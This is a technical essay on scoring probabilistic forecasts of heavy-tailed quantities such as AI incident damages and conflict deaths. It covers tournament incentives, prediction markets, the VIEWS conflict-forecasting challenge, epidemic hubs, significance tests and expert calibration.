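The two forecasters who agree up to $1 billion but expect tail indices of 1.1 and 2 beyond it differ by $2.3 million in their expected damage per incident. On Metaculus they would still enter the same forecast and get the same score, whether the next large loss were $1.1 billion or $1 trillion. The capped forecaster could enter that forecast too. A higher bound would help, but part of the tail would always lie above it.

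### Prizes and the urge to gamble

Tournaments usually have a fixed prize pool, and dividing it can distort forecasts even if the underlying score is proper. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by their total Peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster's log score is than the other forecasters' average. Each entrant's share of the pool is proportional to the square of that total, and entrants with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

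The condition is needed because squaring makes the expected prize larger when the total is more variable. If a forecaster has a total of T and one more question adds s, the square is T² + 2Ts + s². When T is much larger than s, s² hardly matters and the prize rises almost in proportion to s. But a single AI disaster could decide many questions at once, on damages, deaths, regulation and share prices, and together they could change the total by more than T.

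Suppose that a forecaster has 500 points from ordinary questions. Twenty more questions each have a 5% chance of resolving Yes, and everyone knows this. Reporting 10% instead brings 69 points on each question that resolves Yes and loses 5 on each that resolves No. If the tournament is large enough that one person barely affects the total, the expected prize changes as follows:

- If the twenty questions are independent, exaggerating lowers the expected prize by 11%.
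- If one disaster would resolve all twenty as Yes, exaggerating raises it by 30%.

Metaculus typically reduces the weight of questions it judges to be highly correlated with others. In this example, giving each question a weight of one twentieth makes honest forecasting the better choice again. But organizers have to spot the correlation in advance, and past results may not reveal it. Questions about insurance premiums and new laws, for example, could look unrelated in every year without a disaster.

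Winner-take-all contests are much worse. Suppose that 100 forecasters all believe that a loss above $1 billion has a 10% chance this year, and that the best Brier score wins the only prize, with ties broken at random. If everyone reports 10%, each has a 1% chance of winning. But a single entrant who reports 9% wins if no such loss occurs, which has a 90% chance. Others will then report even lower numbers, until a high report offers a better chance of winning. The contest reaches equilibrium when 90 entrants report 0% and ten report 100%, because each again has a 1% chance and nobody gains by switching. None of them reports what they believe, and if the loss occurs, the winner will be someone who reported 100%.

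Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated less extreme contests in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. In one, a forecaster who knew the true distribution for each of five continuous questions competed with 30 others under the scoring rule Metaculus used at the time. When reporting honestly, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the forecast for one question raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

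More questions didn't always remove the problem. In a simulation with 100 participants and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while forecasters whose distributions were centred slightly away from the truth each did so about 15% of the time. Their small errors made their scores more variable, which made a top-five finish more likely.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest drawing the winner by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. This works exactly if each entrant's chance of winning is a linear function of their own score. With n entrants and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is now better, the organizer can set

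chance of winning = ( 1 + own score − average score of the others ) / n

The entrants' chances of winning always add up to one, and none is negative. Entrants do best by maximizing their expected score, whether or not the questions are correlated. But the best of 100 entrants has at most a 2% chance of winning, so winning is only weak evidence of skill.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) proposes two truthful mechanisms for contests with a single prize. The first gives the most accurate forecaster a higher chance of winning than anyone else. The second becomes almost certain to pick the best forecaster as the number of events grows, but it is truthful only if learning about one event wouldn't change forecasters' beliefs about the others. AI damages would often violate that condition, for example when many companies use the same model.

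### Forecasters who dislike risk

Even with a fixed payment rule and no competition, a proper score rewards honesty only for people who want to maximize their average payment. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 × (1 − squared error). Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%.

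For disasters, hedging towards 50% means overstating small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster values a payment by its square root, has no other money, and gets a separate Brier payment for the probability of exceeding each of a series of damage thresholds. The best report for a small probability p is then about (p/√2)^(2/3). A 1% chance becomes 3.6%, and a 1 in 4,000 chance becomes about 1 in 320. In the Pareto example, the reported probabilities fall like x to the power −0.8 instead of −1.2, so a forecaster who believes the mean is finite reports a distribution with an infinite mean.

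The effect depends heavily on whether forecasters consider the payment alone or together with their savings. If the same forecaster counts $50,000 of savings along with a payment of up to $1,000, the reported probabilities rise by only about 1%. Economics experiments suggest that people often consider small payments alone, so the true effect is probably between the two.

A common solution is to pay forecasters in lottery tickets. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) use the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than a smaller one. The forecaster's best strategy is then to maximize the chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. The method needs a score with fixed limits, such as a weighted CRPS that lies between 0 and 1. In their experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities than under the ordinary quadratic rule.

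Later experiments are less encouraging. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the exact chance that a randomly chosen urn was red and asked them to report it. Each report determined the student's chance of winning $8. When the screen showed how each report affected that chance, 41.5% of reports were wrong. When it said only that honest reports maximized the chance of winning, 21.7% were wrong. Wrong reports in the first group tended to shift from the true chance towards 50%.

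Part of the explanation is that small lies barely reduce the chance of winning. A student who reported 70% instead of 80% lowered the chance from 84% to 83%, and had a better chance if the less likely urn came up. The reduction is even smaller for rare disasters. A forecaster who reports 1% for an event with a 1 in 4,000 chance overstates its probability by a factor of 40, but lowers the chance of winning by less than 0.01 percentage points.

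Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* that the lottery-ticket rule led to larger errors than asking people without paying them for accuracy. The rule also took participants more time and effort.

The evidence on whole distributions is better, although thin. In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) had 126 students spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the share of red balls in a cage. Some students received cash and others lottery tickets, and the two groups' average answers differed by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Theory predicted no noticeable difference, because ordinary risk aversion only slightly flattens the distribution people report when they are paid for all of it.

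A slight flattening can still matter in the tail. Moving 0.1% of the probability into the range above $1 billion would be too small to notice in the students' ten ranges, but it would make such losses five times as likely in the Pareto example. None of these experiments tested probabilities close to 1 in 4,000. With a small panel of experts, a sensible compromise might be to tell them that honest reports pay best, give the formula to anyone who asks, and pay most of the fee for careful written reasoning.

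### Markets with a sponsor

A prediction market could let traders set the probabilities by buying and selling. Few people trade on obscure risks, so many markets use an automated market maker, an algorithm that always offers a price and whose sponsor covers any losses. The best-known market maker uses the log score. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives b times the amount by which their change to the market's probabilities improved the log score, or pays b times the amount by which it worsened the score. The sponsor chooses b, which also controls how far each trade moves the price.

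When the payments are added up, the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the sponsor pays b times the improvement from the first forecast to the last. If the market starts with equal probabilities for n outcomes, the sponsor loses at most b × ln n, which happens when the final forecast gives probability 1 to the outcome that happens. More generally, if an outcome with starting probability p happens, the sponsor loses at most b × ln(1/p).

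The sponsor's maximum loss therefore grows with the number of ranges. With b at $100, a market with five damage ranges can lose up to $161. In *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a market on the S&P 500 share index with 524,288 possible values, one for each cent up to $5,242.87. With the same b, that market could lose up to $1,317. They note that the loss has no limit if traders can keep choosing narrower ranges. Their example also counts any higher price as $5,242.87, which is a cap like the capped forecaster's.

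One solution is to run several markets side by side, each with finer ranges and a smaller b. If the first market has two ranges, the second four and so on, and b halves each time, the worst-case losses add up to less than 2.8 times the first market's b, however many markets there are. But traders can earn less by correcting prices in the finer markets, because b is smaller there.

The tail is particularly expensive for this reason. Suppose a market on the largest loss in a year gives losses above $1 billion a 1% chance, while one trader knows that the true chance is about 9.6%, as in the Pareto example. To make correcting the price worth $100 to the trader on average, the sponsor needs a b of about $750 and could lose up to about $3,400. Losses above $1 trillion have a chance of about 1 in 40,000 a year. If the market's price for them is also about ten times too low, the same $100 incentive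 requires a b of about $2.8 million, and the sponsor could lose up to about $36 million.

A different market maker can shift this burden but not remove it. Chen (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, proves that among market makers with the same worst-case loss, none absorbs more trades than another at every price. Some absorb more when prices are near zero or one, where a disaster range would trade, but fewer at middling prices.

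Traders also have limited budgets. Someone who lowers the price of a disaster range owes money if the disaster occurs, so the market has to collect that money in advance. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) describes a version for traders with limited budgets. Traders deposit what they can afford, and the market scales their gains and losses down in proportion and moves its forecast only part of the way towards theirs.

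The top range has no upper end, whichever algorithm sets the prices. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* is a small play-money market on how much harm an AI system will cause within three days by 2027. Its six ranges are measured in thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. The top range, "100+", was priced at 5%, and the site displayed an expected value of 142.

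If each lower range counts at its midpoint, those five ranges together contribute about $3 billion to that figure. The remaining $139 billion must come from the top range, which means the site values that range at roughly $2.8 trillion. No trader bet on that amount, because a share in the top range pays the same for $101 billion in damages as for $10 trillion. So 98% of the displayed expected value depends on a number that trading can't correct.

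### Rewards that come too late

Some payments lose their value before the forecaster receives them. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about antitrust lawsuits against large technology companies. A Yes would bring many points soon, but a No would probably come only after five years, by which time the forecaster wouldn't care about the points. If a reward for No is worth half as much because of the delay, a forecaster who believes in a 10% chance maximizes their expected reward by reporting 18%.

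Badly designed averaging over time can also reward forecasters for exaggerating risk. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used to average each forecaster's Brier scores only over the days until a question resolved. Disaster questions tend to resolve early only if the disaster happens, so early forecasts carry more weight when it does. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that if an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise resolves as No after a year, a forecaster gets the best expected score by opening at 74%. Metaculus avoids this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero.

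A catastrophe pushes reports in the opposite direction. If a reward is worth only a fraction k of its normal value after the catastrophe, a forecaster who believes in a probability p does best by reporting

pk / ( pk + 1 − p )

If a forecaster believes a disaster has a 10% chance, and the reward would be worth a tenth of its usual value afterward, their best report is 1.1%. If the reward would be worthless, their best report is zero. Multiplying scores by a weight that depends on the outcome causes the same problem, but here the weight comes from the disaster's effect on the value of the reward. The problem hardly affects forecasts of a $1 billion fraud, after which money is worth as much as before, but it could affect the top rungs of a damage ladder.

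Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human would die, and is scheduled to resolve in 2300. At one point, the median answer from its 66 forecasters was 2046. No forecaster could collect points for being right, because everyone would be dead.

A sponsor could give an advance payment to a forecaster who expects a catastrophe, and ask for the money back with interest if the catastrophe doesn't happen. This makes the reward worth having, but the forecaster will most likely owe money, so the sponsor has to find someone who will still be able and willing to repay it decades later.

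## What happened when heavy-tailed quantities were scored in real competitions?

Few contests have asked for full probability distributions of a quantity as skewed as AI incident damages. Deaths in armed conflict are nearly as skewed. In *Prediction of armed conflict*, Hegre (2023) describes war death tolls as nearly following a power law, and 99.5% of the observations his group works with are zero.

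Håvard Hegre's group at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University runs VIEWS, an early-warning system for conflict deaths. In 2023 the group invited other researchers to compete, with funding from the German foreign ministry. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the 24 sets of forecasts from 13 teams. Teams could forecast monthly deaths for every country, or for every cell, about 55 kilometres wide, on a map of Africa and the Middle East. About 87% of the country observations and 99% of the cell observations are zero.

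The real test covered July 2024 to June 2025, and teams submitted their forecasts in June 2024. Since there are few wars in a single year, they also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only data up to the previous October. The main score was the CRPS. The organisers also used the interval score of a central 90% interval and a log-type score they call the ignorance score.

### Fifty months and a thousand deaths

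An earlier VIEWS competition scored forecasts of the logarithm of deaths plus one. Hegre's talk illustrates the problem with this using a country that has 49 months without violence and one month with 1,000 deaths. The violent month cannot be predicted from the data, and the task is to find the best single number to forecast for every month.

In a 50-month period with 1,000 deaths in one month and none in the others, a monthly forecast of zero is right 49 times, and a monthly forecast of 20 gives the right total. The constant forecast with the lowest squared error on ln(y + 1), where y is the month's deaths, is about 0.15, because the average of ln(y + 1) is only 0.14. That forecast adds up to about seven deaths instead of 1,000.

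Hegre and colleagues gave two reasons for returning to raw counts. Adding one is arbitrary, and with so many zeros the choice of constant affects the scores. They also expected raw counts to reward models that predict values above zero.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds. Hegre thinks the best forecast in the example is a 98% chance of no deaths and a 2% chance of 1,000. The table gives that forecast's average scores under the later challenge's rules, with two single-number forecasts for comparison.

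| Forecast for every month | CRPS | Log-type score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 20.0 | 0.21 | 400 |
| 20 deaths | 39.2 | 9.98 | 784 |
| 98% none, 2% 1,000 deaths | 19.6 | 0.15 | 400 |

The forecast with the right total has the worst score in every column. The forecast with the right probabilities beats the "no deaths" forecast by 28% on the log-type score but by only 2% on the CRPS. These two forecasts tie on the interval score because a 2% risk lies outside a 90% interval, so both intervals run from zero to zero.

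### What a thousand draws can hold

Teams submitted each forecast as a list of 15 to 1,000 random draws, according to the preprint of Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. The organisers resampled lists with fewer than 1,000 draws to reach that number. A team could also submit a single number, which the organisers turned into draws from a Poisson distribution, but they warned that this probably understates the uncertainty.

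In the Pareto example, a loss above $1 billion has a 1 in 4,000 chance. A list of 1,000 random draws contains no such loss 78% of the time. When it does contain one, the implied probability is at least 1 in 1,000, which is four times too high. So no list of this length can represent the right probability. With 15 draws, even a 1 in 20 outcome is missing 46% of the time, and resampling those draws can't add it.

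One team avoided random gaps by submitting evenly spaced quantiles. This makes the middle of the distribution more reliable but fixes where the forecast ends. In the Pareto example, the highest of 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles is about $560 million, so anyone using this method would be a capped forecaster.

The organisers' simulations showed that 1,000 draws give poor estimates of quantiles outside the 90% interval, so they didn't score a wider one. As a result, the interval score doesn't account for any risk of violence below 5%.

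A list of draws gives zero probability to most exact death counts, so the ordinary log score would often be infinite. For their log-type score, the organisers therefore grouped the counts into 11 bins, from "0" and "1–2" up to "1,001 or more", and added one extra draw to each bin, which makes the worst possible score 9.98.

The extra draws make the score slightly improper. A forecaster who believes that a bin has probability p does best by giving it about 1,011 × p − 1 draws. That is 9 draws instead of 10 for a 1% risk, and none for a risk below about 1 in 1,000. The preprint argues that probably nobody in the contest was thinking about such strategies. That is a fair description of the people, but several teams tuned their models directly on the CRPS, and tuning will exploit a score without anyone intending it.

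### Three scores, three winners

*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists country-level results for 2018 to 2023 for 16 entries, including three by Randahl and Vegelius, plus four simple benchmarks. The table shows some of them, with ranks out of 20 in brackets.

| Forecast | CRPS | Log-type score | Interval score |
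|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder, which looks for similar sequences in past wars | 44.9 (1) | 0.68 (6) | 807 (2) |
| Observed Markov model, which simulates moves between peace and war | 45.9 (2) | 0.58 (1) | 868 (6) |
| ConflictForecast, which uses newspaper text | 47.5 (3) | 0.62 (2=) | 770 (1) |
| Benchmark: the country's last 12 months | 49.4 (7) | 0.65 (4=) | 874 (7) |
| Gaussian process Markov model | 55.0 (10) | 8.90 (20) | 976 (11) |
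| Benchmark: no deaths anywhere | 56.8 (13) | 1.59 (17) | 1,137 (13) |
| Negative binomial additive model | 9.5 million (19) | 0.72 (8) | 187 million (19) |

Each score has a different winner, though the same three models are near the top under all of them. The rankings differ more lower down. The Gaussian process model is in the middle of the table on the CRPS but last on the log-type score, with an average close to the worst possible, probably because its draws were rarely exactly zero. Forecasting two deaths when there were none barely worsens the CRPS, which is based on distance, but it puts the draws in the wrong bin in 87% of cases.

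The additive model made the opposite mistake. Its average CRPS of 9.5 million implies that its expected death toll over the six years was more than ten times the world's population. It still ranked eighth on the log-type score, ahead of a neural network that came fourth on the CRPS, because 2,000 deaths and 10 billion deaths fall in the same top bin. A damage contest with an open-ended top range would have this problem too.

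The choice of score also matters when combining forecasts. Hegre and colleagues planned to weight each entry by the inverse of its CRPS, which would give the additive model about 1/210,000 of ShapeFinder's weight. Weighting by the inverse of the log-type score would give it 94% of ShapeFinder's weight, and the combined forecast would include the additive model's absurd tail.

### Beating the simple benchmarks

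The strongest benchmark, which the organisers call "conflictology", treats a country's monthly death counts from the last 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes. It uses no political or economic data and can't forecast more deaths than occurred in the worst of those months. Only six of the 16 entries beat it on the CRPS, and only the observed Markov model and ConflictForecast beat all four benchmarks on all three scores.

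The organisers added this benchmark after the contest had begun, so they did not count it as official. It did better at forecasting the actual future than it had on past data. In February 2025, PRIO reported that the benchmark led the standings for both countries and map cells. At country level, the observed Markov model came second, closely followed by a negative binomial model from the team behind the additive model. The negative binomial model had ranked 15th of 20 on the CRPS for 2018 to 2023.

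One would expect some reshuffling from a few months of data on wars. The earlier years were also not a clean test, since their outcomes were already known and at least one team had chosen its settings by minimising the CRPS on them. The organisers planned to weight past and future about equally, and to let a committee of four consider criteria such as originality as well as scores.

The ranking of the benchmarks also changed from year to year. In 2022, the deadliest of the six years, the last-12-months benchmark had a country-level CRPS of 124.0, while forecasting no deaths anywhere scored 121.0. The best benchmark that year, at 120.3, gave every country the same distribution, drawn from 20 years of worldwide data. Someone who looked only at that year's CRPS would have concluded that knowing which country is at war is useless. But on the log-type score for the same year, the country's own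 history did better than the world's, at 0.69 against 1.15.

A fourth benchmark repeats the last known monthly count with a little random variation. It scored 9.5 in 2019, almost as well as conflictology, and 679 in 2023. Actual deaths in 2023 averaged 54 per country per month, so the benchmark must have forecast more than 600. It had repeated the October 2022 level for the whole year. The 2023 score accounts for 72% of its six-year average.

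### A few country-months

The CRPS of a "no deaths" forecast equals the number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues found that nine of its ten largest values came from Ethiopia and Ukraine, six of them in 2022, and the tenth came from Yemen in November 2021. Together, 2021 and 2022 account for 61% of the forecast's total CRPS over six years.

Deaths remained concentrated in a few countries after the contest. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a newer forecasting model, counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025. Israel and the Palestinian territories, counted together, were next with 17,427, and 60% of countries had none. The paper's count seems broader than the contest's, since Mexico ranks sixth.

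ShapeFinder beat the observed Markov model by about one death per country per month. Over roughly 190 countries and 72 months, that adds up to 14,000 deaths, or about three months of the war in Ukraine at its 2024–25 rate. A slightly better guess about three months in one country could have reversed their ranking. ShapeFinder's lead over the "no deaths" forecast is more than ten times larger and harder to attribute to luck, though it also depends on a handful of wars.

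The outcomes used for scoring are estimates. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which supplies them, counts only deaths it can verify, and according to Hegre's talk, its coders record a report of "many" dead as 3. The organisers planned to score the final year against the program's monthly provisional counts, because the revised counts come out the following May. Contests on AI damages would have the same difficulty with losses that companies disclose late or only in part.

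### One model and a map full of zeros

Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that their models finished first for map cells in the organisers' evaluation of July 2024 to June 2025. In these models, one set of decision trees estimates the chance that anyone dies in a cell, which sets the share of the 1,000 draws above zero. A second model, trained only on cells with deaths, supplies the sizes of those draws.

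The two steps suit damage forecasts as well, because the causes of an incident may differ from the causes of its size. The steps also gave violence some probability everywhere, even in a cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where more than 99% of the draws were zero and many people died.

The next table compares their main model with the forecast of no deaths anywhere. The last two columns show how much better the model scored.

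| Year | CRPS, no deaths | CRPS, model | Lead on CRPS | Lead on log-type score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 10% | 26% |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.101 | 12% | 30% |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 11% | 31% |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.127 | 0.9% | 30% |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 4.0% | 29% |

The model looks equally good every year on the log-type score, but its percentage advantage on the CRPS nearly vanishes in the two years with the most deaths. The absolute gap in CRPS changes little, staying between 0.009 and 0.015 deaths per cell per month. The percentage falls because the CRPS itself rises with the number of deaths. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's CRPS and the number of deaths is 0.99998. The log-type score is instead correlated with the number of cells with any deaths, at 0.98.

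The CRPS therefore mostly measures how well a forecaster handled the largest battles, while the log-type score mostly measures how well they told violent cells from quiet ones. A humanitarian agency might want the log-type score, but an insurer would want the CRPS. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a project report, already describes work with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on insurance for food crises caused by conflict.

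Mittermaier and colleagues tested whether such small differences are meaningful by simulating forecasts of varying accuracy for data with the same share of zeros. They concluded that the small gaps probably reflect sizeable differences in quality. This supports the ranking in a typical year but not in the tail, because testing the tail would require simulated errors as rare as the real ones.

Another of their checks is less convincing. When they ranked the models country by country, theirs did poorly in countries without violence, where a forecast of exactly zero is perfect. Their models clearly won when they kept only countries and years in which someone died, but selecting cases by outcome also favours the alarmist in the Pareto example. Their models win on the full data too, so the conclusion may well be right, but this comparison can't support it.

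A processing detail changed one result far more than any modelling choice did. Mittermaier and colleagues give the last-12-months benchmark a log-type score of about 0.86 in every year, while the organisers give it between 0.08 and 0.10. The difference probably comes from resampling. If the scorer adds 11 extra draws to a list of only 12, the best possible score is 0.82, even for a forecast that is certain and correct. With a list of 1,000 draws, the best possible score is 0.014. The tree model's lead on this score is about 90% against the benchmark figures from Mittermaier and colleagues, but roughly 15% against the organisers' figures.

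### Epidemic forecasts at a surge

Epidemic hubs collect forecasts from many teams each week and usually publish a combined one. Because infections multiply, the quantities they forecast also have quiet stretches and sudden surges. RespiCast, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, covers flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) uses the weighted interval score to evaluate two winters of its forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead.

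With the 23 quantile levels of the COVID-19 hubs, the highest of which is 99%, this score behaves simply in a surge. Once the outcome y is above every quantile that a forecaster gave, the score is

WIS = y − (2/23) × (sum of each level τ times its quantile)

Once an outbreak has passed the top quantiles of two forecasters, each extra case adds exactly one point to both forecasters' totals, so the gap between their scores stops growing.

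Suppose two forecasters agree on 22 quantiles for next week's hospital admissions, but the first puts the 99% quantile at 5,000 and the second puts it at 20,000. If 50,000 patients are admitted, the second forecaster scores 1,291 points better, a lead of less than 3% because both scores are above 43,000. In an ordinary week with admissions below 5,000, the second forecaster scores 13 points worse. The gain from one surge therefore offsets the losses from 99 ordinary weeks, which is appropriate for a 99% quantile.

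Bosse and colleagues found that raw scores in the European COVID-19 hub penalise overshooting a peak far more than missing an upswing at low case numbers. Modellers therefore have more reason to worry about predicting a surge that doesn't come than about missing the start of one.

Metaculus has published results from weekly human forecasts of the 2023/24 flu season in ten US states. Here too, the median forecast of peak hospital admissions started below the eventual peak and rose towards it during the season. This held whether the combined forecast weighted everyone equally or gave more weight to people with better records, but the uncertainty narrowed around the peak only with the second method. The ten states faced the same virus in the same winter, so their results are closer to one observation than to ten. The study kept only the median and quartiles of each week's forecasts, so it can't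 show whether any forecaster's upper tail included the peak.

### Numeric questions about AI

Forecasting platforms have asked numeric questions about AI for years, but many concern benchmarks, whose scores have a natural limit. The table shows how the Metaculus community did on three numeric AI questions. The middle columns give the quartiles of the community's forecast, so half of the probability lay between them.

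| Question | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition test, January 2022 | 86.5% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Best score on PASCAL-Context, an image labelling test, without extra training data, February 2023 | 61.7% | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| Best perplexity on One Billion Word, a language test where lower is better, January 2022 | 21.2 | 21.5 | 20.3 |

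All three outcomes fell outside the middle half, each time on the side of faster progress. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss three independent questions one time in eight, so the misses alone are weak evidence. The chance of all three missing in the same direction is lower, at 1 in 32. But these questions aren't independent, because AI progress affects all of them, and three examples are too few to establish a rate.

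The size of a miss again depends on the units. The median forecast for ImageNet accuracy was 86.9%, 1.4 points below the outcome of 88.3%. Expressed as error rates, the forecast was 13.1% and the outcome was 11.7%. On a log scale, the miss is seven times as large when measured by error rate as when measured by accuracy.

Quartiles would be even less informative for damages. In the Pareto example, the upper quartile is $3.2 million, and incidents above it account for 79% of the expected damage.

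## How can forecasts of disasters that have not yet happened be judged?

In the conflict contest, three months of one war could have reversed the order of the top two models. There are fewer large losses for comparing forecasters of AI damages, and none yet of the size that worries governments most. Researchers have proposed several ways to judge forecasters without waiting for disasters, and scorers need these methods more when the wait would be longer.

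### How many incidents a ranking needs

Suppose one forecaster reports the Pareto example, which is the truth, and a rival reports a tail index of 1.5. The honest forecaster expects damage of $6 million per incident and the rival expects $3 million. On a loss of y million dollars, the honest forecaster's log score is better by

0.3 × ln y − 0.223

The logarithm of the loss averages 0.833, so the average lead is 0.0269 per incident. But the lead has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the honest forecaster is behind on every loss below $2.1 million, which is 59% of them. The average over n incidents has a standard error of 0.25/√n, so the lead reaches twice its standard error when

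n = (2 × 0.25 / 0.0269)² ≈ 350

At 400 incidents a year, that takes less than a year. But when the expected difference is only two standard errors, a test at the usual 5% level would still miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 680 incidents. The CRPS needs more incidents than the log score, about 455 to reach two standard errors.

The wait becomes much longer if the rival is wrong only about large losses. In the table, the rival gives the correct probability of exceeding a threshold but uses an index of 1.5 for losses above it.

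| Where the rival's index is 1.5 | Rival's expected damage | Incidents needed | Time at 400 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | $3.0 million | 350 | 10 months |
| Above $100 million | $4.8 million | 88,000 | 220 years |
| Above $1 billion | $5.2 million | 1.4 million | 3,500 years |

The scorer always needs about 350 losses in the region where the forecasts differ. Collecting that many losses above $100 million would take 220 years, and AI systems will change in that time, so scores alone can't settle a disagreement about losses that large.

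A scorer can do this calculation before any incident happens. Statisticians call it power analysis, and *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) uses it to find the smallest sample at which a scoring rule can distinguish a wrong forecast from the truth. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends doing such checks before looking at the observations. Its simulations include records with two to 20 expected earthquakes, spread over 2,000 to 20,000 bins that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake.

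### Is the lead just luck?

Economists usually compare two forecasters with the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The scorer subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on every incident, averages the differences and divides the average by its standard error. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the scorer concludes that one forecaster is better. When the two are equally good, the scorer should reach that conclusion only 5% of the time.

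Dependence between incidents makes the test weaker. Suppose that incidents come in groups of 20 with a shared cause, such as a defect in one provider's model, and that the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large as it would be for independent incidents, so the comparison that required 350 incidents now requires about 2,300.

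The test can allow for mild dependence by adjusting the standard error, but this is not enough when dependence is strong. Coroneo and Iacone (2024) found in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that as dependence grows, the test becomes less able to detect the better forecaster, and past a certain point it often finds differences between equally good forecasters.

In short-horizon forecasts of euro area inflation, for example, a simple statistical model was more accurate than always forecasting 2%, the official target, but the test did not detect the difference. A constant forecast stays wrong in the same direction for long stretches, so each new error adds little information. As a result, a good forecaster may find it harder to prove an advantage over a poor benchmark than over a decent one. Repeating last year's total, an obvious benchmark for AI damages, could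 easily cause the same problem.

The test also assumes that the score differences have finite variance, so it can't be used on scores of expected damage in the Pareto example. In simulations, Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, found that when the variance is infinite, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time can give them up to 70% of the time, however long the record is.

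Their remedy is to calculate the same statistic on many shorter stretches of the record and use the spread of the results, instead of 1.96, to decide how large a lead must be to count as significant. They applied it to forecasts of exchange rate risk in emerging markets. One elaborate model beat each of nine competitors on the standard test, but with the corrected test they couldn't rule out that simple forecasts from a rolling window of past data were just as good.

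No correction can make up for losses that are missing from the record. The capped forecaster's small lead on the CRPS is the same on every incident below $1 billion. If no loss in the record reaches $1 billion, as is likely with 1,000 incidents, the standard error of the difference is zero, so the test statistic is infinite and favors the wrong forecaster.

Some newer tests make no assumptions about dependence, but Coroneo and Iacone note that they require score differences to stay within fixed bounds. A weighted CRPS that stays between 0 and 1 meets this condition, but the log score doesn't.

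### Testing experts on known quantities

When the outcomes of interest have not happened yet, a scorer can test forecasters on quantities that are already known. The most developed version of this approach is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Scientists have used it to assess volcanic eruptions and the loss of ice sheets.

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each quantity of interest and for seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average have one true value below the 5% quantile, nine between 5% and 50%, nine between 50% and 95%, and one above the 95% quantile. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would produce a pattern at least as far from this split as the one observed.

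An expert whose counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1 has a calibration score of 1, while an overconfident expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and weights the experts in proportion to the product. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence.

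Cooke and Abigail Colson have tested the method by using some seed questions to set the weights and others to check the combined forecast. Their results mostly favour these weights over equal ones. Robert Clemen questioned in 2008 whether the advantage was reliable outside the questions used to set the weights.

For damage forecasts, the bigger problem is that three quantiles give little information about the tail. In the Pareto example, the 95% quantile is $12 million, and 61% of the expected damage comes from larger losses. The capped forecaster would give the same three quantiles as the honest forecaster and so receive the same weight. More seed questions wouldn't change this. Even if experts gave their 99.975% quantile, there is only a 0.5% chance that any of 20 answers would lie above it.

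Seed questions need to include ordinary incidents in realistic proportions. Questions only about famous disasters, such as the cost of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, would reward alarmist forecasters, because every answer would be large. But a realistic mix would again contain few large incidents.

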